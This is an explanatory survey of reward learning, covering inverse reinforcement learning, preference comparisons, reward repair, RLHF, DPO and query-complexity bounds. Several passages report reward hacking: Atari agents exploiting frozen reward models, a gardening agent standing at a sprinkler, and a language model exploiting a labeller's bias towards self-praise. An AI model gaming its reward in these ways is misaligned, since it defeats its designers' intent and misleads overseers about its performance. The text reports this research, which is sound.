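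Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner that can design the environments needs only a few of them to learn as much about the reward as behaviour can reveal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant, if the demonstrator's choices are noisy in a way the learner knows. Two discount factors in one environment can also be enough, because reward shaping that leaves behaviour unchanged at one discount factor generally changes it at another. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a test, based on the rank of a matrix, for whether a particular set of experts is varied enough.

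These results are consistent with the fact that shaping never changes the best policy. When a reward may depend on the next state, demonstrations cannot reveal the shaping in any environment, but the shaping is also harmless in all of them. When a reward may depend only on the state and action, the designer has to average the shaping over the possible next states. That average is correct for only one environment, so demonstrations from a second environment reveal the shaping.

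Demonstrations need a skilled operator, while changing the friction or the weight of an object in a robotics lab takes little effort. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the learner choose the conditions for each demonstration. The learner cycles through all the available environments until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then picks the environment where the expert's behaviour depends most on the reward weights that are still uncertain. In the experiments, this method learned equally transferable rewards from up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods. The guarantees assume that the learner knows the features and how random the expert's behaviour is, and there is an additional error if the expert departs from that model.

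### Pushing a robot arm

A person who wants to change only one thing about a robot's behaviour shouldn't have to demonstrate the whole task. If a robot arm is carrying a mug too high above a table, the person can push the arm down. Conventional controllers treat the push as a disturbance and return the arm to its planned path as soon as the person lets go, so the person has to keep pushing.

Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, treat the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong reward. The robot bends the rest of its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push and takes the result as the path the person wanted. It then updates its reward weights and plans a new path while the task is still under way:

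new θ = old θ + α · [Φ(person's path) − Φ(robot's path)]

Here Φ lists the feature totals of a path, and α sets the size of the change. Suppose the robot's path has a total height of 12, the bent path has a total of 9, and α is 0.1. The weight on height then falls by 0.3, and the robot keeps the mug lower from then on. The rule has the same form as the one for taxi routes, since both change the weights in proportion to the difference between the person's totals and the agent's.

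Ten people tested the method on a robot arm that tilted a cup, lifted it too high or carried it over a laptop. Each person tried each task twice with the learning robot and twice with a conventional one. With the learning robot, they used significantly less force, spent less time pushing and got results closer to the goal. On a seven-point scale for how well the robot understood them, they gave the learning robot 5.1 and the conventional one 1.7. They didn't find the learning robot any easier to predict.

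The test conditions favoured the method. All ten participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers set the goal and showed them the desired path. The robot's model already included the two features that mattered in each task, the robot's speed and the feature it was getting wrong. If the model lacks the relevant feature, the robot will attribute a push to the features it has. A robot whose model includes height but not distance from the laptop may respond to a push away from the laptop by keeping the cup lower everywhere. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) proposes that the robot learn less from a correction that would be a poor way to achieve any of the goals in its model, because such a correction is probably about something else.

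The update also treats each push as a separate event. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) argues that this loses information, because people often need several connected pushes to fix one problem.

### When people cannot show the task

A cloned policy is trained to match the demonstrator, including their mistakes. An agent that infers a reward can do better than the demonstrator if the mistakes are random. Under the weights inferred from the ten trips, the driver's average return was about 0.81, while an agent that drove briskly every time would get 1.25.

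Consistent mistakes are harder to correct for, because they look like preferences. Suppose a new driver wants to save time but can't judge the gaps between cars, so always stays behind the lorries. An agent that assumes the driver could have overtaken will conclude that the driver would rather lose four minutes than make a close pass, and it will become more confident of this with every trip it observes. To avoid the error, the agent would have to exclude from the choice set any action the driver can't perform, but it usually has no way of knowing which actions those are.

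People can't demonstrate some tasks to an agent. For example, nobody can make a humanoid robot run by setting the force at each of its joints several times a second. But the twenty people who watched Ma and colleagues' simulated runners could still say which one ran better.

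## How do agents learn from comparisons?

A person can train a simulated runner just by choosing which of two runners looks better, if the agent can turn many such choices into a reward. Researchers call this preference-based reinforcement learning. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups introduced it independently in 2011. The name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF) came later and now covers other signals besides comparisons.

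Some early systems asked people to compare whole runs and assumed the reward was a weighted sum of hand-written features. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead asked people to compare short clips, modeled the reward with neural networks, and succeeded at much harder tasks. Most later methods follow their framework closely.

### Two clips and a choice

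A deep-learning agent may need thousands of hours of experience, so nobody can reward its actions by hand. Christiano and colleagues use the person's answers to train a reward model, which then scores everything the agent does. Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more of the predicted reward.
2. The system cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the agent's runs. A person picks the better clip, calls a tie, or says that they can't tell, in which case the system discards the pair.
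3. The reward model trains on the answers collected so far, and its new predictions feed back into the first process.

The reward model gives every step a number, and the sum over a clip is the clip's predicted return. The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two returns into a probability that the person prefers the first clip. Training then reduces the cross-entropy loss, which for one pair is

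loss = −[μ₁ · ln P(first preferred) + μ₂ · ln P(second preferred)]

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are 1 and 0 if the person chose the first clip, 0 and 1 if they chose the second, and ½ each for a tie.

Suppose the model predicts a return of 3 for the first clip and 2 for the second. The probability that the person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73.

| Person's answer | Loss | Effect on the predicted difference |
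| --- | --- | --- |
| First clip | 0.31 | Rises, with strength 0.27 |
| Tie | 0.81 | Falls, with strength 0.23 |
| Second clip | 1.31 | Falls, with strength 0.73 |

Each answer changes the reward model in proportion to the gap between the answer and the model's prediction, so surprising answers change it most. A mistaken answer can therefore have a large effect. If the model predicts that one clip's reward is 10 higher than the other's, and the person presses the wrong key, the loss is about 10. To limit this, Christiano and colleagues assume that people choose at random 10% of the time. The lowest probability the model can give any answer is then 0.05, which limits the loss to about 3.

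Muslimani and colleagues (2026) replaced the cross-entropy loss with a smooth version of the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient that a network can train on. The loss for a pair is 1 − tanh(α · d), where d is the predicted return of the preferred run minus that of the other, and α sets how sharply the loss responds to d. The loss never exceeds 2, however wrong the prediction looks. They proved that when α is very large, random labelling errors leave the best reward function unchanged, as long as every label is more likely to be right than wrong. In Lunar Lander and two simulated-robot tasks, reward models trained with this loss did as well as or better than those trained with cross-entropy. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the reward models captured different driving styles more distinctly.

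### The results of 2017

Christiano and colleagues first tried tasks that already had a reward, hid it from the agent, and used it only to measure success. They also removed indirect clues by blacking out the score on the Atari screen and letting runs continue after a robot fell over, because the agent would have learned from an early ending that falling was bad.

Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then answered each question in three to five seconds. On eight simulated-robot tasks, agents trained with 700 of these labels came close to agents trained on the true reward. The researchers repeated the runs with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, depending on the task, except on Ant, the four-legged walker, where people did better. Their instructions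 told them to prefer an upright robot, which happened to be useful reward shaping.

The Atari games were harder. Across seven games, agents trained on 5,500 human labels usually did as well as agents trained on the same number of labels from the program, or slightly worse. They often did only as well as agents trained on 40 per cent fewer of the program's labels. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, training on human labels worked better than training on the game's own score, because an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes a car and the contractors tended to reward any progress towards overtaking.

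The human results come from one run per task, and one of the researchers did the labelling for two of the robot tasks, so small differences between results from human labels and results from a program's labels are weak evidence that either kind works better.

The best-known result came from a task that had no existing reward function. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, learned to do backflips and land upright after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The two-legged HalfCheetah learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons. The researchers made these comparisons themselves.

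Human feedback cost little because people saw only a small fraction of what the agent did. In Atari, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips contain 275,000 steps, about half a per cent of the 50 million steps of training. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a run cost about $25 for computing and $36 for five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage.

The reward model learned much more from clips than from single frames, because people needed time just to understand what they were looking at. The researchers also had to keep asking people for comparisons throughout training. When they collected all the labels at the start, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the same rally repeated endlessly. The reward model had not learned from the early clips what was wrong with such a rally.

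### Starting from demonstrations

Early in training, an agent's clips are all similarly poor, so a person has little basis for preferring one to another. Each answer also takes three to five seconds and gives at most one bit of information, so a person can provide only about a thousand bits an hour. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) therefore started with recordings of an expert player. The agent first learned to copy the expert, then improved through comparisons. In some versions, the system also labeled pairs of clips automatically, by assuming that any clip of the expert was better than a clip from the agent's first attempts.

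Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. They mattered most in games where points are hard to find. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents made no progress from comparisons alone. Adding about 1,000 comparisons to the demonstrations was enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. In Enduro, however, the expert played poorly and the demonstrations hurt the agent's performance.

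A program produced most of these labels. When contractors gave the labels instead, the agents did better in one game, Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. One cause was that people preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. The reward model learned to value the places where this happened, so the agent stayed there and repeated itself. Another cause was that people treated dying as bad in Montezuma's Revenge, although the game's score does not penalize it.

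Ibarz and colleagues also took reward models from successful runs, froze them, and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found loopholes, and their predicted reward climbed while their game score collapsed. The frozen models did not significantly improve results in any of the nine games. When labelling continues during training, people see a loophole in the clips as soon as the agent uses it often, and they can prefer clips without it.

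### Asking where the reward models disagree

Because each label takes a person's time, the agent should ask about the pairs it will learn most from. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different random samples of the labels. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and kept those on which the models' predictions differed most.

Suppose the models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that a person will prefer the first clip of one pair, and 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 for another pair. The average is 0.5 for both pairs, but the variance is 0.107 for the first and 0 for the second, so the system selects the first pair for the person to judge. The person's answer will show that at least one of the models is wrong.

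In practice the savings have been small and unreliable. Christiano and colleagues found that on some tasks the method did worse than asking about random pairs. Ibarz and colleagues saw no improvement and went back to random pairs, which were also quicker to select. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) found that the method helped with a four-legged walker and the harder robot-arm tasks, but not with two simpler walking robots. Methods with proven guarantees choose their questions on stricter principles (see "How much feedback does theory say is needed?").

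### Exploring first and relabelling old experience

PEBBLE saves labels in two other ways. An untrained agent twitches at random, and there is no sensible answer to which of two twitches is better. So before anyone gives feedback, the agent spends 10,000 steps looking for variety. Its only reward in this phase is

r = log(distance from the current state to its k-th nearest neighbour among the states visited so far)

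which is high in places unlike those it has seen. By the time the person arrives, the clips show recognisably different behaviour.

The second change lets the agent reuse old experience. Efficient learning algorithms store experience and train on it repeatedly, but each stored step carries the reward that the reward model gave it at the time. These rewards go out of date as the model changes. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by using algorithms that discard old experience, but such algorithms need far more experience to learn. PEBBLE keeps the experience and recalculates every stored reward whenever the reward model changes, which takes computing time but no extra labels.

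With 1,400 answers from a program, PEBBLE trained three walking and running robots as well as the same learning algorithm did with the true reward. The researchers' own version of Christiano's method, given the same number of answers, did worse than its algorithm did with the true reward. For the four-legged walker, relabelling alone improved performance a lot, and exploration improved it further.

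Lee and colleagues then gave feedback themselves, teaching Hopper to backflip with 50 comparisons, whereas the 2017 study used 900. This suggests a large saving, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the researchers judged the flips by eye and the learning algorithms were different. They also found that a two-legged robot could earn the maximum reward under one benchmark's handwritten reward function by hopping on one leg. With 200 comparisons, they trained it to walk on both legs.

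Training a robot arm to open a window or a drawer still took between 2,500 and 50,000 labels, depending on the task, so many that only a program could supply them.

### Borrowing from earlier tasks

In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) reduced the number of comparisons needed to train robot arms by reusing what was learned from earlier tasks. A reward for opening a door is similar to one for opening a drawer, since in both cases the arm has to reach a handle and move it.

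They pretrained the reward model on ten tasks whose rewards they knew. The pretraining method, MAML, searches for starting weights from which a few steps of training on any one task's comparisons will produce a good reward for that task, rather than for a single reward that suits all ten. On a new task, the agent adapts these weights to the person's answers. Each time new answers arrive, it returns to the pretrained weights and adapts them again using every answer so far. Continuing from the previously adapted weights worked less well.

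With 200 to 2,500 labels per task, about a twentieth as many as PEBBLE uses, the method solved nearly all of six new tasks. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from so few labels. But the pretraining used 6,000 comparisons for each of 25 variations of each of the ten tasks, or 1.5 million comparisons. A program could answer them all because the rewards were known. The method therefore saves the person time on the new task, but it depends on having suitable old tasks. Hejna and Sadigh expect that starting from scratch would be better for a task very unlike the ten.

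They left out PEBBLE's exploration phase, which they found made little difference for robot arms. A walking robot soon discovers most of what it can do by trying varied movements at random, but an arm that does the same may never touch the object it needs to move, such as a drawer.

### When the two clips look the same

Because so few labels were needed, Hejna and Sadigh could have a person compare the clips instead of a program that adds up the true reward. Many of the pairs on which the reward models disagreed most looked identical to a person. The clips might differ by a slight change in the angle of one joint, which the program can judge perfectly but a person can't see.

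Asking a person to compare two clips is informative only if their answer is reliable. If they can pick the better clip 95 per cent of the time, one answer provides about 0.71 bits of information. At 55 per cent, it provides about 0.007 bits, so the agent learns about as much from a hundred of these answers as from one of the more reliable ones. The method for selecting which clips to compare accounts for how unsure the reward models are, but not how unsure the person will be.

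Hejna and Sadigh made three changes. They let people skip a pair instead of guessing, though skipped pairs still counted toward the limit on questions. They asked about more randomly chosen pairs, which are usually easier to tell apart; in the robot-arm tasks, the first half of the questions used random pairs. They also trained the policy for longer between rounds of questions, so that new clips would reflect the agent's current estimate of the goal.

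Pretraining also made the comparisons easier for people to answer. An arm with a pretrained reward model soon starts handling objects, so a person might compare a closed window with an open one. With PEBBLE, the same person was still choosing between two almost identical arm positions late in training. On the two robot-arm tasks, people skipped fewer of the pretrained agent's comparisons and answered more of them correctly.

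An expert in the method trained agents on four simple tasks, using between 36 and 100 comparisons for each. The pretrained agent learned to close a window with 64 comparisons, while PEBBLE failed. PEBBLE made some progress too when the task was closing a door, probably because an arm can shut a door by slamming into it. When other users tried a simple reaching task, the results held up as long as a user's answers agreed with the true reward at least about 75 per cent of the time.

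### Repairing a written reward

A designer who has already written a reward function usually got much of it right. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* keeps the written reward and learns only a correction, g:

repaired reward = written reward + g

The method needs a reference policy, which can be mediocre, such as a rough imitation of human driving. In each round, the agent trains on the repaired reward, and a person compares its runs with those of the reference policy. If the agent is exploiting a loophole, even a mediocre reference policy will look better, so the comparison shows where the reward is wrong.

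Given the answer, the correction could still either raise the reward for what the reference policy did or lower it for what the agent did. The method favours lowering the agent's reward. It adds two penalties to the cross-entropy loss. One applies to any correction to pairs that the written reward already ranked correctly, and the other applies to any correction to the preferred run in the other pairs. Both penalties shrink as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows, so the labels can outweigh this preference if it is wrong.

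An invented example with four possible actions shows what the choice of repair achieves and where it can fail. The reference policy always takes action B.

| Action | Written reward | True reward, case 1 | True reward, case 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| B (reference) | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| D | 7 | 9 | 7 |

The agent starts with A, and the person prefers B. The repair lowers the reward for A below 3, so D now has the highest reward. In case 1, D is the best action, and the agent found it after one comparison. If the repair had instead raised the reward for B above 9, the agent would have copied the reference policy and never tried D. In case 2, the agent also moves to D. The person prefers D to B, but the written reward already ranks D above B, so it needs no further repair and the agent never discovers that C is better.

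The researchers tested the method on the pandemic, insulin and traffic simulations that Pan and colleagues had used, and on a small grid world where an agent waters tomatoes. The grid world's written reward has a loophole because all the tomatoes look watered when the agent stands at a sprinkler.

The competing methods failed there. One learned a reward from scratch. Runs that visited more tomatoes won every comparison, so after 1,800 comparisons the method rewarded the agent for being at a tomato, and the agent stayed at a single plant. Another also corrected the written reward but compared the agent's runs only with each other. All of these runs headed for the sprinkler, and the better ones passed more tomatoes on the way. The correction therefore raised the reward along that route, and the agent never visited the rest of the garden.

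Reward repair matched or beat every alternative on all four tasks, with three runs each, and its policies always ended up better than the reference policy. After two rounds, it was already well ahead on every task except traffic, where it tied with learning from scratch. In the insulin simulation, however, training for much longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse, so that reward could still be exploited.

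A program answered every comparison. Each round paired every run of one policy with every run of the other, which came to 361 comparisons for tomatoes and traffic, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic.

### From clips to written answers

Language models can be trained the same way, with a person comparing two answers to the same prompt instead of two clips. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues found that about 5,000 comparisons were enough to change a model's writing style. Models they trained to summarise articles, using 60,000 comparisons, mostly copied whole sentences. The labellers liked these summaries, possibly because copied sentences are easy to check for accuracy. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to general instructions.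 Their labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine gives 36 comparisons.

Language-model training usually adds a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which is the model as it was before this stage:

objective = predicted reward − c · (divergence from the reference policy)

The constant c sets the strength of the penalty, which keeps the model close to the kind of answer that people have compared, where the reward model is most reliable. The penalty works when the reference policy is already good, as a capable language model is. In the four tasks of the reward-repair experiments, the reference policy was not good, and methods that relied on such a penalty did worse than repair.

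A second AI model can compare answers instead of a person. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model a prompt, two answers and a written principle, and asked which answer fitted the principle better. They used its choices to train for harmlessness and human labels to train for helpfulness. AI labels cost little and follow written rules that anyone can inspect, but the model being trained can learn to exploit the labelling model's consistent mistakes, as happened with the planted bias towards self-praise.

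**Training without a reward model.** *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, skips the reward model. For any reward r, the policy π that maximises the objective above is known exactly. It multiplies the reference policy's probability of each answer by exp(r/c) and rescales. Reading this backwards, every policy implies a reward:

r(answer) = c · ln[π(answer) / π_ref(answer)] + a constant for the prompt

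The constant cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so the implied rewards can be used directly in the Bradley–Terry model. The cross-entropy loss then trains the policy itself.

Suppose c is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved the probability of the other. The implied difference in reward is 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14. The predicted probability of the person's choice is now about 0.53, up from 0.5 before training, and further training would raise it more.

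Kaufmann and colleagues note that researchers had long neglected this direct method before language models revived interest in it. With a separate reward model, developers can test the model on its own and use it to score new behaviour that nobody has labelled. The direct method in its basic form learns from a fixed set of pairs, so it can't detect a fault that those pairs don't show.

Developers of open models have combined both shortcuts. For *Tulu 3* (2024), Lambert, Morrison and colleagues had GPT-4o rate answers from several models, turned the ratings into pairs, and trained directly on the pairs. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), by Geng, Ivison and colleagues, dispensed with the AI judge too. It paired answers from a small model with answers from an even smaller one and assumed that the small model's answers were better. A larger model trained on these pairs performed as well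 as Tulu 3, although it was stronger than both of the models that produced the answers. The pairs showed it a direction of improvement, which can be right even when neither answer is good.

### How many labels?

Published label counts range from a few dozen to more than a million. *Llama 2* (2023), by Touvron, Martin and colleagues at Meta, has the largest count in the table.

| System | Task | Comparisons | Who answered |
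| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hejna and Sadigh | Four simple tasks, after pretraining | 36–100 | One expert user |
| Lee and colleagues | Backflip | 50 | The researchers |
| Hejna and Sadigh | Robot arm, after pretraining | 200–2,500 | Program |
| Christiano and colleagues | Simulated robots | 700 | Mostly contractors |
| Christiano and colleagues | Backflip | 900 | The researchers |
| Lee and colleagues | Walking and running | 1,400 | Program |
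| Christiano and colleagues | Atari | 5,500 | Contractors |
| Ibarz and colleagues | Atari, with demonstrations | Up to 6,800 | Program or contractors |
| Reward repair | Four flawed rewards | 361–6,241 per round | Program |
| Lee and colleagues | Robot arm | 2,500–50,000 | Program |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Summaries | 60,000 | Contractors |
| Touvron and colleagues | Chat assistant | Over 1 million | Contractors |

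The number of comparisons is a poor measure of effort unless the questions are alike. At four seconds each, the 5,500 Atari labels take about six hours, and 50,000 robot-arm labels would take about 56. The 6,241 pandemic comparisons would take about seven hours at that speed, but nobody could make one in four seconds, because each is between two complete histories of an outbreak, with 192 decisions about restrictions in each history.

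## How much feedback does theory say is needed?

An experiment shows how many labels were enough for one task. A theorem can show that a certain number is enough for every task of some kind, or that no method could succeed with fewer. Theorists call the number of labels the query complexity and count it separately from the sample complexity, which is the number of interactions with the environment, because a simulator can run for much longer than a person can keep labeling.

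### Counting bits

Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of ten features, and each weight has one of 32 possible values. Identifying one weight takes 5 bits of information, so identifying all ten takes 50. A yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit, so no method can guarantee finding the weights with fewer than 50 answers, even if every answer is correct.

Mistakes raise this number. If each answer is right with probability p, it provides at most

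1 + p · log₂ p + (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits. That is 0.28 bits when people are right 80 per cent of the time, so the agent needs at least 180 answers. At 55 per cent, the minimum rises to about 6,900.

An agent may need less information than this, because many different weights can lead to the same best policy. But it may also need far more answers, because the count assumes that every question halves the remaining possibilities. Suppose a parcel belongs on one of 1,000 shelves. Identifying the shelf takes about ten bits of information, so ten yes-or-no questions are enough if each one asks about half of the remaining shelves. A robot that can only ask about one shelf at a time may need 999 questions.

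### Explore first, then ask

*Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2022) gives a bound on the feedback needed by an agent that can ask only about single actions. In its setting, a run lasts H steps, and every action in every state is either good (reward 1) or bad (reward 0). A person labels state-action pairs as good or bad and sometimes mislabels one.

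The agent starts with reward-free exploration, in which it receives no outside reward. It gives itself a bonus for trying a state-action pair, and the bonus shrinks each time it tries that pair again. This leads it to collect enough data about the environment to plan for any reward specified later. PEBBLE's exploration phase served a similar purpose, but without a theoretical guarantee.

The agent then learns the reward for each time step separately:

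1. It collects all the state-action pairs it met at that step into a pool.
2. It picks the most informative pair in the pool, adds it to a list of questions, and repeats this until the list is long enough.
3. The person labels every pair on the list.
4. The agent fits a function that predicts the probability of the label "good" for any pair. It sets the reward to 1 where this probability is above one half and to 0 elsewhere.

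Once it has a reward for every step, it plans a policy from the stored record, without returning to the environment.

To find the most informative pair, the agent considers functions that could describe the person's answers. It looks for two that nearly agree on every pair already on the list but disagree as much as possible on a new one. Suppose a delivery robot's list contains many spills but no delays. The functions that are still plausible will agree about spills but may differ widely about delays, so the robot will ask about a delay next.

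The choice of questions doesn't depend on the answers, so the person can label the whole list in one sitting. The agent can reuse its exploration for a second task and needs only new labels. The number of labels needed stays the same if the agent uses someone else's data instead of its own exploration, but the policy will be poor if that data doesn't cover good behaviour.

### The margin and the eluder dimension

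The bound depends on two quantities. One is the margin Δ, which measures how reliable the person is. Kong and Yang assume that for every state-action pair, the probability of the label "good" differs from one half by more than Δ. A person who is right at least 80 per cent of the time has a margin of about 0.3, and one who is right 55 per cent of the time has a margin of about 0.05. The assumption rules out any action that the person is as likely as not to label "good" (see "Why do the guarantees fall short of practice?").

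The eluder dimension is the length of the longest possible list of questions in which no answer can be predicted from the answers before it. An answer counts as unpredictable if two candidate functions nearly agree on all the earlier questions but disagree on this one. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) describes the eluder dimension as the number of worst-case mistakes a learner has to make before it can identify the function.

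For a weighted sum of ten features, the eluder dimension is about ten, because exact answers to ten well-chosen questions determine all the weights and therefore every other answer. For a table of 400 unrelated rewards, the dimension is 400, because no entry reveals anything about another. In the shelf problem it is about 1,000, even though the answer contains only ten bits. The eluder dimension reflects how much one answer reveals about the others, which the bit count leaves out.

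In Kong and Yang's bound, dim is the larger of the eluder dimension and a second measure, which reflects how many distinguishable functions the candidates include. For a weighted sum, both are roughly the number of weights. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of labels is

H · dim² / Δ²

### Why a better policy needs no more labels

This formula doesn't contain ε, the amount by which the agent's policy may fall short of the best one. The reason is in the proof, which has three parts for a single time step.

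First, random labeling mistakes largely cancel out when the agent fits its function. With high probability, the squared differences between the fitted and true probabilities sum to at most about dim over all the questions.

Second, the agent can't stay uncertain for long. The disagreement at a pair is the most that any two plausible candidates differ there. The eluder dimension, dim, limits the number of questions with a disagreement above b to about dim × (dim/b² + 1). The agent always asks about the pair with the largest disagreement, and this maximum never rises, so after roughly 4 · dim²/Δ² questions the disagreement is below Δ/2 everywhere in the pool, including at pairs the person never saw.

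Third, the fitted probability is within Δ/2 of the true one at every pair. The algorithm rounds its function to one from a finite list, which adds an error of at most Δ/2, so the total error is at most Δ. Suppose the margin Δ is 0.3 and the person would call some action good with probability 0.83. The agent's estimate is then at least 0.53, and it assigns the right reward because this is above one half.

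The agent therefore recovers the reward exactly on the whole pool. Because rewards are either 0 or 1, a close enough estimate is sufficient to identify the true reward, and further labels don't improve it. If rewards could take any value, a better policy would need a more precise estimate, and halving the error would take about four times as many labels.

A better policy still takes more exploration. For an environment with S states and A actions, Kong and Yang's agent needs about H⁴SA/ε² + H³S²A/ε runs. With 100 states, 4 actions and 50 steps, it needs about 7.5 billion runs to find a policy that scores within 1 point of the best, on a scale that goes up to 50. Getting within half a point takes about 20 billion runs but no more labels.

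### The bound in numbers

The table evaluates the formula for a reward with dimension 10 in a task of 50 steps, again without constants or logarithms. The last column gives the minimum found by counting bits, assuming the labels must identify ten 5-bit weights for each of the 50 steps.

| Labels that are right | Margin | Labels per time step | Labels for 50 steps | Minimum from counting bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
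| 95% | 0.45 | 494 | 25,000 | 3,500 |
| 80% | 0.3 | 1,111 | 56,000 | 9,000 |
| 60% | 0.1 | 10,000 | 500,000 | 86,000 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 40,000 | 2,000,000 | 346,000 |

At four seconds per label, 56,000 labels would take 62 hours, and 2 million would take more than a working year. Kong and Yang point out that practical systems learn complex tasks from about 100 to 1,000 queries.

The two label counts in each row differ by a factor of about six or seven at every accuracy, because the information in an unreliable answer is roughly proportional to Δ². Any method needs many more labels when the labels are less reliable, so any improvement would have to come from the dependence on the reward's dimension. The bit count grows in proportion to the dimension, while Kong and Yang's bound grows with its square.

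Much of the total comes from treating the reward at each of the 50 steps as a separate function. In most tasks the reward is the same at every step, so the agent could pool all its state-action pairs. The count for labels that are 80 per cent reliable would then fall to 1,111, close to the range that Kong and Yang cite, although the missing constants would raise it again.

A small simulation needed far fewer labels than the formula gives. In Kong and Yang's test environment, the agent takes one of ten actions, lands in one of 20 states and takes one of three more actions. With five features and a margin of 0.05, the formula gives 20,000 labels. The simulated agent got within 0.01 of the best return with about 150. To get within 0.02, it needed about 70 labels when it chose its own questions and about 200 when it chose them at random. With 100 labels, the average shortfall from the best return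 fell from 0.05 to 0.005 when the margin rose from 0.02 to 0.1.

The simulation supports the bound's main predictions, that choosing which questions to ask reduces the number of labels needed and that the margin matters a great deal. But it is a weak test of how the method scales, because the agent can encounter only about 70 different state-action pairs, and 150 labels is enough for about two per pair.

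### Comparing whole runs

Most systems ask people to compare runs, and the amount of feedback needed then depends on ε again. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that also finishes exploring before it asks for feedback. Once the agent has learned how the environment behaves, it looks for two policies whose expected feature totals differ in a way that its earlier pairs of runs haven't covered. It runs both policies and adds the two runs to its list of comparisons. When the list is complete, a person compares the runs in each pair, and the agent fits the reward weights to the answers with the Bradley–Terry model.

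For a reward with d features, the number of comparisons that guarantees a policy within ε of the best is about

κ² · d² / ε²

leaving out factors for the length of the task and the size of the features. The quantity κ measures how little the person's choices reveal about the size of a difference. If D is the largest possible difference between two returns, κ is 2 + e^D + e^(−D).

| Largest difference in return | Chance of picking the better run | κ | κ² |
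| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 26 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 23,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 485 million |

Kong and Yang's agent needs fewer labels when people are more reliable, but here the bound becomes enormous when a person almost always picks the better run, because the agent now has to learn how much better it is. If a person prefers a run 99.995 per cent of the time when it is 10 points better, their answers would barely change if it were 11 points better. The bound allows for the worst case, in which such lopsided comparisons matter, even if most of the pairs on the list are close.

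With ten features, returns that differ by at most 1, and an ε of 0.1, the formula gives about 259,000 comparisons. Halving ε raises this to about a million.

The label count doesn't depend on the number of states or the complexity of the environment's dynamics. Zhan and colleagues compare their method with a 2021 method by Pacchiano and colleagues, which collects feedback throughout exploration and needs about (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² labels. With 100 states, 4 actions, ten features and κ at 5.1, asking for labels only after exploring reduces the label count by a factor of about 155, while the number of runs stays about the same.

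Zhan and colleagues reduce κ by asking the person to compare two actions in the same state instead of two whole runs. The person judges each action by how well things could go if the agent acted perfectly afterwards. κ then depends on the most reward that one bad action can lose, the same quantity that determined whether DAgger worked well. If whole runs can differ by 10 points but no single action loses more than 1, κ falls from 22,000 to 5.1. However, the person has to foresee how a perfect agent would continue after each action.

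### Turning comparisons back into rewards

Wang and colleagues show that a go-between can turn comparisons into numerical rewards, so that existing reinforcement learning algorithms and their guarantees carry over.

The go-between keeps one fixed reference run and a set of all the reward functions that fit the answers so far. When the learning algorithm needs the reward for a new run, the go-between checks whether these functions give nearly the same difference in reward between the new run and the reference. If they do, it returns that difference without asking anyone. If they don't, it has people compare the two runs many times and converts the proportion of comparisons the new run wins into a difference in reward. For example, a run that beats the reference 73 per cent of the time is 1 point better under the Bradley–Terry model.

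The eluder dimension limits how many runs can cause such disagreement, so the number of questions doesn't grow with the number of runs. The algorithm needs about κ² · dim² / g² questions, where g is the largest error in the rewards that it can tolerate. It needs no more experience to learn from comparisons than it would with the true reward.

The number of labels can still be huge if the reward has no structure. By the formula, a 50-step task with a table of 400 unrelated rewards needs about 400 million labeled comparisons of single steps to get within 5 points of the best return, out of a possible 50.

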